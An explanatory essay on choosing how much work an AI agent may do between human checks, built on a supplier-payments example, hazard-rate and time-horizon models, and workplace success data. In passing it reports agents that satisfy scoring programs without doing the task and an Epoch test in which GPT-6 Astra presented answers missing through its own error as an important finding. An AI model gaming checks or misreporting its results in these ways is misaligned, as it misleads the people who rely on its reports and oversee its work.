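# How Much Work to Delegate Between Checks, Given the Loss a Principal Can Tolerate

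## The decision: how much unchecked work to allow

In delegation, a *principal* (a person or organisation) hands work to an *agent* (a person or an AI system) but still bears the loss if the work goes wrong. A principal who checks everything gains little from delegating, but without any checks, the principal learns of mistakes only from the damage. Most delegation falls between these extremes, so the principal must decide how much work the agent may do before someone checks it. That decision depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how likely a check is to catch one, how much time and money a check takes, and how large a loss the principal can bear.

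Suppose the owner of a small company has an AI agent process payments to suppliers. The agent reads invoices, matches them to orders, fills in bank details and sends the money. The job would take a skilled bookkeeper 40 hours. We call this 40 *human-hours*, where a human-hour is the work a skilled person would do in an hour, even if the agent finishes the job in an afternoon. A review costs $60, whatever amount of work it covers. Each human-hour of work costs $6 to redo and puts $2,000 of payments at risk, and the owner can bear a loss of $10,000. Half the time, the agent gets through 20 human-hours without a serious error.

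A *checkpoint* is a point at which someone examines the work and accepts, corrects or undoes it before the agent goes on. The *interval* is the amount of work between two checkpoints, which the owner has to choose. *Exposure* is the most the owner could lose through work done since the last checkpoint. Three human-hours after a review, it is $6,000. If a review reveals a mistake, the owner can use *rollback*, undoing work to return to the last checkpoint known to be good. All this matters more because some mistakes are not obvious. A *silent error*, such as two swapped digits in a supplier's account number, stays unnoticed until someone checks, unlike a crash halfway through an invoice.

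### Too many checks, or too few

Reviewing every payment would cost the owner more than redoing the entire job. Even reviewing less often, after each human-hour of work, would take 40 reviews and cost $2,400, ten times the $240 cost of redoing it.

Besides costing money, frequent checks can become less effective, because people who approve a long stream of similar requests tend to stop reading them. Users of the coding tool Claude Code approved 97% of the prompts that asked permission for an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone proves little, since most of those prompts were probably harmless. But Anthropic also hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.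 A worried owner might well do better than 13.6%, because the testers had no projects of their own at stake and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check. The decline within sessions is harder to explain by how the test was set up.

At the other extreme, the owner reviews once, at the end. That costs $60, but by then the exposure has reached $80,000, eight times what the owner can bear. Bookkeeping mistakes also build on earlier ones. Penrose Labs, a research team, had AI models close the books of a real software company using a year of its data. The trade outlet ifa reported that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but later drifted more than 15% away. Those mid-2025 models were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date, but the way errors compounded still matters to anyone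 planning a single review at the end.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) simulated tasks in which each step had a fixed chance of becoming a checkpoint, and averaged the completion time over 5,000 runs for each setting. Across three kinds of task, average completion time followed a U-shaped curve as checkpoints became more frequent, because rollback took a lot of time when there were few checkpoints and confirmations did when nearly every step had one. The simulations measured only time, so they don't account for losses such as money sent to the wrong account.

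Three lines of research bear on where the lowest point of such a curve lies. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have studied how often a long calculation should save its state so that a fault does not lose the whole run. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) extends that theory to errors that are not noticed immediately. Organisational researchers have studied since the 1950s how long employees may use their own judgement before a superior reviews the result, and economists have added the problem of employees whose aims differ from their employer's. The newest line began with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR. METR rates AI agents by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the agent is predicted to complete it with a stated probability,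 usually 50% or 80%.

### A constant rate of error

To compare intervals, the owner needs to know how the chance of an error grows with the amount of work. The *hazard rate*, written λ, is the chance of a first serious error in the next small unit of work, given none so far. The simplest assumption is that λ is constant.

Cut a stretch of T human-hours into n equal slices. Each slice is free of serious errors with probability of about 1 − λT/n. The whole stretch is clean only if every slice is, which has probability (1 − λT/n)^n. As the slices get thinner, this approaches

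P(no serious error in T human-hours) = e^(−λT)

and the chance of at least one serious error is therefore 1 − e^(−λT). Aupy and colleagues use the same expression for the chance of a fault between two saved states of a computer.

The *half-life* is the amount of work an agent gets through without a serious error half the time, so it is the T at which e^(−λT) equals one half. Solving for λ gives

λ = ln 2 / half-life = 0.693 / 20 = 0.0347 per human-hour.

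For the payments agent, this gives a 97% chance of a clean first human-hour, 71% for ten, 50% for 20 and 25% for 40.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed this model for AI agents, measuring task length by the time a human would need. He reasons that a long task consists of many successive steps, and an error in any of them can make the whole task fail. Doubling the length of a task then squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, a payments agent that has just done 19 human-hours of work without error is exactly as likely to make an error in the next human-hour as an agent that has just started. The constant failure rate is a working assumption, which Ord has since abandoned in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.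 Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot by themselves establish whether the rate is constant.

### What an error costs

The formula gives the chance of an error but not the size of the resulting loss, which depends mostly on whether anyone can correct the error.

The mildest loss is work that somebody must redo. If the agent books a batch of invoices to the wrong budget and nobody outside the company notices, the owner rolls back and pays $6 for each human-hour of work redone, or $240 for the whole job. Checkpointing in computing developed to limit this sort of loss, since a fault there mainly wastes machine time. Rollback can still fail, because a computer keeps only a limited number of saved states, and if a silent error goes unnoticed for long enough, they may all contain it. Aupy and colleagues call this an irrecoverable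 failure, and the calculation must restart from the beginning.

Other damage grows until someone notices it. If the agent stores the wrong bank account for a supplier, every later payment to that supplier also goes to the wrong place. Losses from employee fraud grow in a similar way. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collected from its members. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds detected within six months and $1.115 million for those that ran longer than five years. Each further month added about $9,400 to the loss across all cases, and $6,400 for billing schemes, which are the most similar to the supplier example and typically ran for 14 months.

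The comparison is loose, because fraudsters mean to do harm and usually hide it. Owners and executives also steal faster than ordinary staff and go undetected for longer, so part of the difference between short and long frauds comes from who was stealing. Still, the loss from an agent's honest mistake, like the loss from fraud, keeps growing until somebody looks.

Some harm cannot be undone. FedNow is the US Federal Reserve's service for instant payments, and under the federal rules in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022), a bank that accepts a payment must credit the payee immediately. Instant payments are irrevocable, as wire transfers are. Atlanta Fed (2023) notes that the sender can ask the receiving institution to return the money, but the sender may not get it back. A review an hour after a payment to the wrong account can prevent another one, but it is too late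 to stop the first.

Agent software does little to help here. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with lasting memory, distinguishes restoring an agent's internal records from reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment or a deletion. Rollback of any kind was the rarest capability in the systems it covers, and rollback of outside effects was even rarer.

The owner also can't tell from the agent's permissions which actions are final. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) makes this point and sorts the tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. In its experiments with files, databases and browsers, recovery depended on details such as whether a copy of the earlier state existed and what had changed since. So the owner can partly control whether an error is reversible. If the company saves a copy of the supplier list before the agent edits it,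 it can roll back a bad edit that might otherwise be permanent.

In the payments case, redoing an hour's work costs $6, but the payments made in that hour could lose $2,000. An interval between checks that is acceptable given the cost of rework may therefore be too long given the possible loss from payments.

### What checks change

Reviewing the agent's work more often does not, by itself, make the agent err less. Over the full 40 human-hours, the chance of at least one serious error is 1 − e^(−0.0347 × 40), or 75%, regardless of the interval between reviews. With a review every ten human-hours, each quarter of the job has a 0.707 probability of being free of serious errors, so the probability for the whole job is 0.707^4, or 25%, which leaves the same 75% chance of at least one error. The result is also the same with forty reviews.

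What the interval does change is how much work follows an error before anyone finds it. If an interval of T human-hours contains a serious error, the first one comes on average 1/λ − T/(e^(λT) − 1) human-hours after the start, an expression that Aupy and colleagues derive for computer faults. The agent does the rest of the interval with the error in place. For the payments case, assuming that a review catches every error, the figures are these:

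| Interval (human-hours) | Cost of all reviews | Chance of a serious error somewhere in the job | Average work between an interval's first error and the review (human-hours) | Exposure just before a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60 | 75% | 24.5 | $80,000 |
| 10 | $240 | 75% | 5.3 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $2,400 | 75% | 0.5 | $2,000 |

The 75% applies only to the first pass through the job. Redone work can also go wrong, and longer intervals between checks cause more rework, so the total number of errors rises slightly as checks get rarer.

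The errors in the lower rows are smaller only if someone acts on what the review finds. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) models a firm that pays reviewers to score a deployed agent's work and engineers to repair the agent. If the firm cannot adjust repairs in response to the scores, because it has no engineers to spare or fixed the repair schedule in advance, evaluation does not change the expected loss from failures, however often the firm evaluates. The firm then loses whatever it spent on evaluation. Similarly, if an accountant records the owner's misdirected payments in a file that nobody opens, the owner has spent $60 on a review that saves no money.

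More frequent inspection can reduce failures when the findings go back to the agent. In *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a second AI model inspected a coding agent's work at fixed intervals and wrote advice into the material the agent was working from. On 155 software bugs that the agent had failed to fix alone, it fixed 23.87% with an inspection every 3 steps and 14.19% with one every 15 steps. The advice is the likely reason for the difference, since it changed what the agent did next. The inspecting model was also stronger than the agent's (GPT-5.2 against GPT-5-mini), so an owner who knows less about bookkeeping than the agent should not expect the same benefit. On the 145 bugs that the agent had fixed alone, the success rate stayed above 88% at every interval, so the extra inspections mostly used up computing.

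An agent can also check its own work. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) found that each standard deviation of extra checking on earlier tasks was associated with 0.82 times the odds of a wrong or missing answer on the next, after adjustment for the underlying model and the task. Whatever makes an agent check more may also make it more accurate in other ways. In the payments case, the 20-hour half-life already includes the effect of any self-checking. The owner's reviews are additional, and they leave λ at 0.0347 unless feedback from them changes how the agent works.

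## Measuring how often an AI agent fails

The payments agent's half-life of 20 human-hours is invented. For a real agent, the principal needs a measured half-life, and the best-known measure is METR's time horizon. It is based on a finding in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the time a task takes a human expert strongly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it. METR attributed this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one.

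### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times people on its tasks, most of which are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and they work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks. A typical task had about four human attempts, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead.

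METR then runs the agent six times on each task, starting from scratch each time. A program scores each run as a success or a failure. Agents sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, so METR searches for such runs and has several people review the suspicious ones.

For each agent, METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the chance of success S on a task that takes a human time t:

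S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since at t = h the formula gives 1/(1 + 1). The exponent β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The odds of success, S/(1 − S), equal (h/t)^β, so the logarithm of the odds falls linearly with the logarithm of human time. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds.

The 80% horizon is the length at which S = 0.8. That requires (t/h)^β = 1/4, which gives

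80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1 and a sixteenth when β = 0.5, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in how much work they do reliably.

### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes a person, not the agent. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

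A horizon is not a safe interval between checks either. If the owner of the payments company let the agent work for 20 human-hours between checks because that was its 50% horizon, the exposure would reach $40,000, with a 50% chance of a serious error. By contrast, a failed programming exercise on one of METR's test machines costs almost nothing.

A horizon is also hard to apply to payments because METR's long tasks are single pieces of work that can't be split up easily, such as debugging a complicated system in which each fix reveals a new fault. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Paying suppliers is closer to the mathematics problems, since most invoices have little to do with one another, although a wrong account number stored on Monday can misdirect a payment on Thursday. So the owner can't look up "40 hours" on METR's curve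 to find the chance that the job goes well. The half-life in the payments case describes the rate of serious errors across many small jobs, and the owner can estimate it only from payments data.

An owner's estimate of a job's human-hours may also not match METR's measure. People who do METR's tasks come to them without background, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. If an experienced bookkeeper who knows every supplier needs 40 hours for a job that would take a newcomer 60, an owner who uses the bookkeeper's time underestimates the job's length on METR's scale.

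An agent with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still succeed consistently on some of them and fail consistently on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. An agent's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from the fitted success rates if every run were independent. Running the agent again on a task it has failed is therefore less useful than one would expect from the average success rate, while learning which tasks it fails is more useful.

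Someone who lets an agent send money would probably want to know the length of task it completes 99% of the time. METR does not publish this figure. With β = 1, the formula puts it at 1/99 of the 50% horizon, or about seven minutes for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. To measure it, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and it says very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on a few faulty tasks. If the scoring program for one task in a hundred rejected correct answers, a perfect agent would score no higher than 99%. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but the growth rate is of little use for estimating its present length.

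### How long the horizons are, and how uncertain

By early 2026, the strongest agents were becoming too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, said the estimates were noisy because the suite had few very long tasks and METR had more often guessed how long those tasks take humans. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

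In November 2026 METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had reported a long-run trend of doubling every 196 days, or less than fourfold growth a year. At the faster rate, the best agent's horizon more than triples in six months, so a principal who bases the interval between checks on last spring's best agent may be checking today's far too often, at least for work that resembles METR's tasks.

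Progress was weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers rate the designs. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is harder when nobody agrees on what counts as a good answer. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

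The human times are another source of error. METR's original analysis treats the length of each task as exactly known, although it is often based on only a handful of people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) includes the uncertainty in those times when estimating the horizons. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon might be about five hours or about 28. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time, which matters to forecasters, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a principal choosing an interval needs the length of the horizon itself, which is less certain.

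The shape of the fitted curve matters less for today's agents. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, requiring only that longer tasks never be easier on average. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose nearly as METR had assumed. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

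Their curves predicted held-out results better than the standard fit on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models in the data, which ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, the different curves were nearly the same. But the longest tasks took about 30 human-hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond that.

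### Success rates on work that people delegate

METR chooses its tasks partly because a program can score them, whereas data from inside companies cover the work that employees hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, without human help. In March the rates had been 23% and 13%.

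These rates can go into METR's formula. If the typical task in each group is near the middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours, using the geometric mean), a logistic curve through the two points gives these rough horizons:

| | 2–4 human-hours | 4–8 human-hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| November 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

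A curve through two points always fits perfectly, so these fits don't test whether the logistic shape is right, and the last column extrapolates to tasks far shorter than any in the data. Still, the implied 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times while the 80% horizon hardly changed, as the curve flattened and β fell from about 1.0 to 0.66. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the rates provide little evidence that they became dependable on short ones.

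"Without human help" is also a different standard from passing METR's scoring program. A nearly perfect run may count as a failure because a researcher answered one quick question, while an agent can finish alone and leave an undetected error. The 46% therefore doesn't measure the chance that a two-to-four-hour piece of work is free of serious errors, which is what the payments owner would want to know.

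The rise since March is hard to interpret because the tasks changed too, in ways that a table sorted only by length doesn't show. In September the first report in the series, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), said that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If a three-hour task in November was harder than a three-hour task in March, the figures understate how much the agents improved. But researchers also learn what agents are good at, and if they stopped delegating the kinds of jobs that had gone badly, success rates would rise even if the agents hadn't improved.

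The kind of work seems to matter more than a doubling of length. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and most other coverage led with the overall success rate of 46%. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but at only 25% of complex coding for inference, the software that runs a finished model. On the November curve above, a task would have to become about 40 times longer for success to fall from 79% to 25%. That comparison is crude, since the coding tasks may also have been longer. But an owner who knew only the overall rate would check the agent's work on training runs too often and its inference code too rarely.

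Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested agents on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which graders used the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the items on the grading lists, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in November, in which none of six models, including those two, met the employee standard.

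One of the October failures should worry a principal. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. A reader who saw only the write-up might well have believed it. The agents did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch removed one simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. So even in this small organisation, the right amount of checking ranges from very little to a full review, depending on the task.

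### The gap between benchmark and workplace horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that horizons from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. Naam compares them with OpenAI's internal data and with figures from the model card (the technical description published with a release) of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate for each company's models is 33 times their workplace horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. For the most capable AI available on September 1, Naam gives a benchmark estimate of 26.7 hours. This is 133 times OpenAI's workplace horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies workplace horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The rough curve above gave 16 minutes for OpenAI, so Naam's figure is at least plausible.

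However, the benchmark horizons in this comparison are extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. METR did not measure them. Naam records the objection that the index may not be the ideal measure, and the objection seems fair. If β is 1, an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, far longer than the tasks in METR's earlier suite. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. Naam can't rule this out because Anthropic has not released comparable data, but such a lead would not explain the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which are for OpenAI's and Google's models.

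The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Employees sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix that depends on data the company doesn't have. If a fifth of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and any real agent's 80% horizon would shrink to almost nothing. With β = 1, a 10% share of impossible tasks halves the 80% horizon but shortens the 50% horizon by only a fifth. A 19.4% share makes the 80% horizon 33 times too short, enough to account for Naam's entire gap for OpenAI. The true share may not be that high, but the ratio is very sensitive to it.

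The 50% horizons are more reliable, but they also differ. OpenAI's November rates imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a rival's model from the start of the year, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks, and the lower end of its confidence interval was 5.3 hours. METR would expect a gap in this direction, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from employees than on those in METR's original suite.

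Naam is therefore probably right that a principal should not plan around a benchmark horizon, though the factor of 33 deserves little weight. A principal should also be cautious about the workplace horizons of nine and 12 minutes, because they lie in the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that human time barely predicts difficulty. If the same is true of office work, a small change in the success rate could move an 80% horizon from five minutes to 25. Impossible requests are a flaw in the data, but they are also part of the work that arrives, so it matters to a principal whether the agent reports that it is stuck or hands over something that only looks finished.

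### What a principal can measure

Published horizons can help a principal choose an agent to try, but they are a poor guide to how often it will fail at a particular company's work. Outside software, even a task's length may not help much in predicting failure. Nguyen and Fithian cite work by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes a human was a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The agent's success rate on the principal's own tasks, recorded separately by length and kind, is more useful.

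The payments owner could get one by running a trial. Suppose the agent works in batches of four human-hours, and an accountant reviews each batch. The exposure never exceeds $8,000, which is within the $10,000 the owner can bear. After 30 batches, or three 40-hour jobs, the reviews have cost $1,800. An agent with a true half-life of 20 human-hours would deliver about 26 clean batches out of 30. Under a constant hazard rate, that result gives an estimated half-life of

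4 × 0.693 / −ln(26/30) = 19.4 human-hours,

very close to the truth. But 26 clean batches out of 30 are also compatible with a success rate anywhere from 70% to 95% (a standard 95% confidence interval), and so with a half-life anywhere from eight to 51 human-hours.

Sorting the batches by kind makes each estimate more relevant but less precise. Payments to existing suppliers may go wrong far less often than payments to new ones, whose bank details the agent has to enter for the first time. If the owner splits the trial evenly and finds 13 clean batches out of 15 for new suppliers, the half-life for those payments could be anywhere from six to 73 human-hours. The owner would need more batches to narrow the range, and some old results may stop applying when the company switches to a newer model. Until the range is narrower, the cautious choice is to plan with a half-life near the bottom of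 it. The estimate also assumes that the accountant caught every serious error, and any missed errors would make the agent look more reliable than it is.

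## How risk builds up as a task gets longer

Suppose the owner knew for certain, from a very long trial, that the payments agent gets through 20 human-hours of work without a serious error half the time. The owner still wouldn't know how often the agent makes a serious error in one hour of work, or in ten minutes. That depends on how risk builds up during the work, which researchers disagree about.

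### Constant risk

The simplest model is the constant hazard rate that Ord proposed in 2025. It requires only that an hour of work carry the same risk however one divides it into steps, whether six ten-minute steps or one 20-minute step and forty one-minute ones.

Under this model, a small gain in reliability per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) shows that an agent which gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without an error. This works out to 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%.

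The model has a single parameter, so it is easy to test. The amount of work that an agent completes with probability p should be

half-life × ln p / ln 0.5

which puts the 80% horizon at 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in METR's data at the time, the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought the difference was within the noise, and judged that a constant hazard rate fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two parameters. That was a judgement from the plots, without a formal comparison.

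People did not fit the model so well. They succeeded about half the time on METR tasks of 1.5 hours. A constant hazard rate would put their success rate at about 6% for 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting early mistakes. Alternatively, the human success rate may fall slowly because it is an average over people of different ability.

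### Curves with falling risk

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s stretches or shrinks the curve, and the shape k sets how the hazard rate changes as the work goes on. If k is 1, the rate is constant. If k is below 1, the rate falls, so an agent that has survived the first few hours is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was at the start. If k is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a part that wears out. Zhao reports Hamilton's estimates of k as 0.6 to 0.9 for leading AI models and about 0.37 for people.

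Every model's shape was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord, writing in February 2026, that hazard rates probably decline as a task goes on. The shape had hardly changed from older models to newer ones. Progress had come from s, which lengthens every horizon by the same factor, so the 99% horizon had stayed about the same small fraction of the 50% horizon. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a more human shape, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. But its estimated shape was similar to those of other agents. Ord found this puzzling and attributed it partly to noisy data.

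How small that fraction is depends on the curve. With a 50% horizon of 20 human-hours, as in the payments case, the 99% horizon is

- 20 × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5) = 0.29 hours, or 17 minutes, with a constant hazard rate
- 20 × (1/99)^(1/0.8) = 0.064 hours, or 4 minutes, with a log-logistic curve (the kind METR fits) of slope β = 0.8
- 20 × (ln 0.99 / ln 0.5)^(1/0.6) = 0.017 hours, or 1 minute, with a Weibull curve of shape 0.6.

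The curves are much closer together on longer work:

| Curve | Success at 1 hour | At 10 hours | At 40 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 97% | 71% | 25% | 6.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 92% | 64% | 36% | 3.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 89% | 63% | 35% | 3.0 hours | 1 minute |

At 10 and 40 hours, the last two curves differ by less than two percentage points. Telling them apart would take the same large set of very short tasks as measuring a 99% horizon. Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fits slightly better but considers the Weibull slightly more plausible. The curves that Hamilton actually fitted gave 99% horizons that differed 20-fold, and Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain". Even 50% horizons depend on choices like these. METR (2026) noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to these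 choices as agents became too capable for its tasks, and that correcting one statistical mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

The short end of these curves shouldn't be taken literally. With the human shape of 0.37, a bookkeeper with a 50% horizon of 20 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than one second, but competent people don't have a 1% chance of making a serious error in their first second of work.

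The owner couldn't afford to hold every interval to a 99% standard. Reviewing the work every 17 minutes would take 138 reviews over the job and cost about $8,300. Reviewing it every minute would cost about $140,000.

### Tasks that differ in difficulty

Now suppose half of the company's payment jobs involve new suppliers and have a half-life of five human-hours, while the other half involve existing suppliers and have a half-life of 215 human-hours. The hazard rate is constant within each kind of job. Across all jobs, the success rate would be 74% at five hours, 61% at ten, 54% at 15 and 50% at 20.

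The risk never falls during any job. It only appears to fall if these four numbers are read as the history of a single job, in which the agent has a 26% chance of failing in the first five hours but only a 7% chance of failing between hours 15 and 20 if it gets that far. The drop appears because the long jobs that go well are mostly those with existing suppliers.

In this example, the 99% horizon is about eight minutes for all jobs together, but four minutes for new suppliers and more than three hours for existing ones. Sorting the jobs this way would help the owner far more than choosing the right curve.

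Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao worked out which curves it could explain. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks whose hazard rates are each constant but differ between tasks. Zhao also considers tasks that differ in difficulty but share a Weibull shape k, for which the observed curve shows only that k is at least as large as the slope β. A slope of 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard rate that falls during each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazard rates and mixed difficulty, a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, below the range Hamilton found for leading models.

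Ord's conclusion that an agent's risk falls as it works does not follow from Hamilton's fit, though the fit may well describe how success rates vary across METR's tasks.

Variation in task difficulty also affects the more familiar horizons. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Moss allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, which changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. An average over easy and hard tasks can be a poor forecast for a typical task.

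### What repeated runs add

When tasks differ in difficulty, an agent's attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Of the METR tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model solved about a third on every attempt and never solved another third.

Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k. Suppose the risk that accumulates over a task of length t is Z × t^k, where Z is the difficulty of that particular task. One run succeeds with probability e^(−Z × t^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2Z × t^k). Doubling the accumulated risk has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times longer, so

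chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/k) × t.

This holds for any mix of difficulties, provided the mix is the same for short tasks as for long ones.

On a curve with a slope of 0.8, two runs of a task at the 50% horizon would both succeed 33% of the time if k is 0.8, 36% if k is 1 and 43% if k is 2. If GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the one-third of tasks where its results were mixed, two runs would both succeed about 42% of the time. This rough figure is closest to the one for k = 2, which means a rising hazard rate.

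Zhao did the full calculation on METR's two published sets of runs and found no clear evidence in any version of the analysis that the hazard rate falls within tasks. For the strongest models, it seemed to rise. In the main analysis, the 95% interval for k was entirely above 1 for all five of these models in the older set and for nine of ten in the newer one. GPT-5's estimated k was 3.7 in one set and 2.2 in the other.

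These results are fragile. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten intervals in the newer set was entirely above 1. Runs that METR launched together may share a fault, which would make them agree more often and raise k, so Zhao compared only runs from different batches. The older result held for all five models. The newer data allowed this comparison for only five models, and the result held for three of them.

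### Longer tasks can be harder from the start

Even a reliable estimate of k would describe risk within a task only if the first steps of a long task are as hard as those of a short one. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it could easily be false. If eight-hour programming tasks tend to involve more existing code than one-hour tasks, their first hour may be harder too. Success would then fall steeply with task length even if the risk stayed constant throughout each task. METR's data can't show whether the assumption holds, because METR runs each task at only one length and scores only the final result.

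Zhao ran four experiments in which the short task was exactly the beginning of the long one. The model received a starting number and two lists. At each step it had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Each experiment used 100 new problems, and the model attempted each problem eight times at each length.

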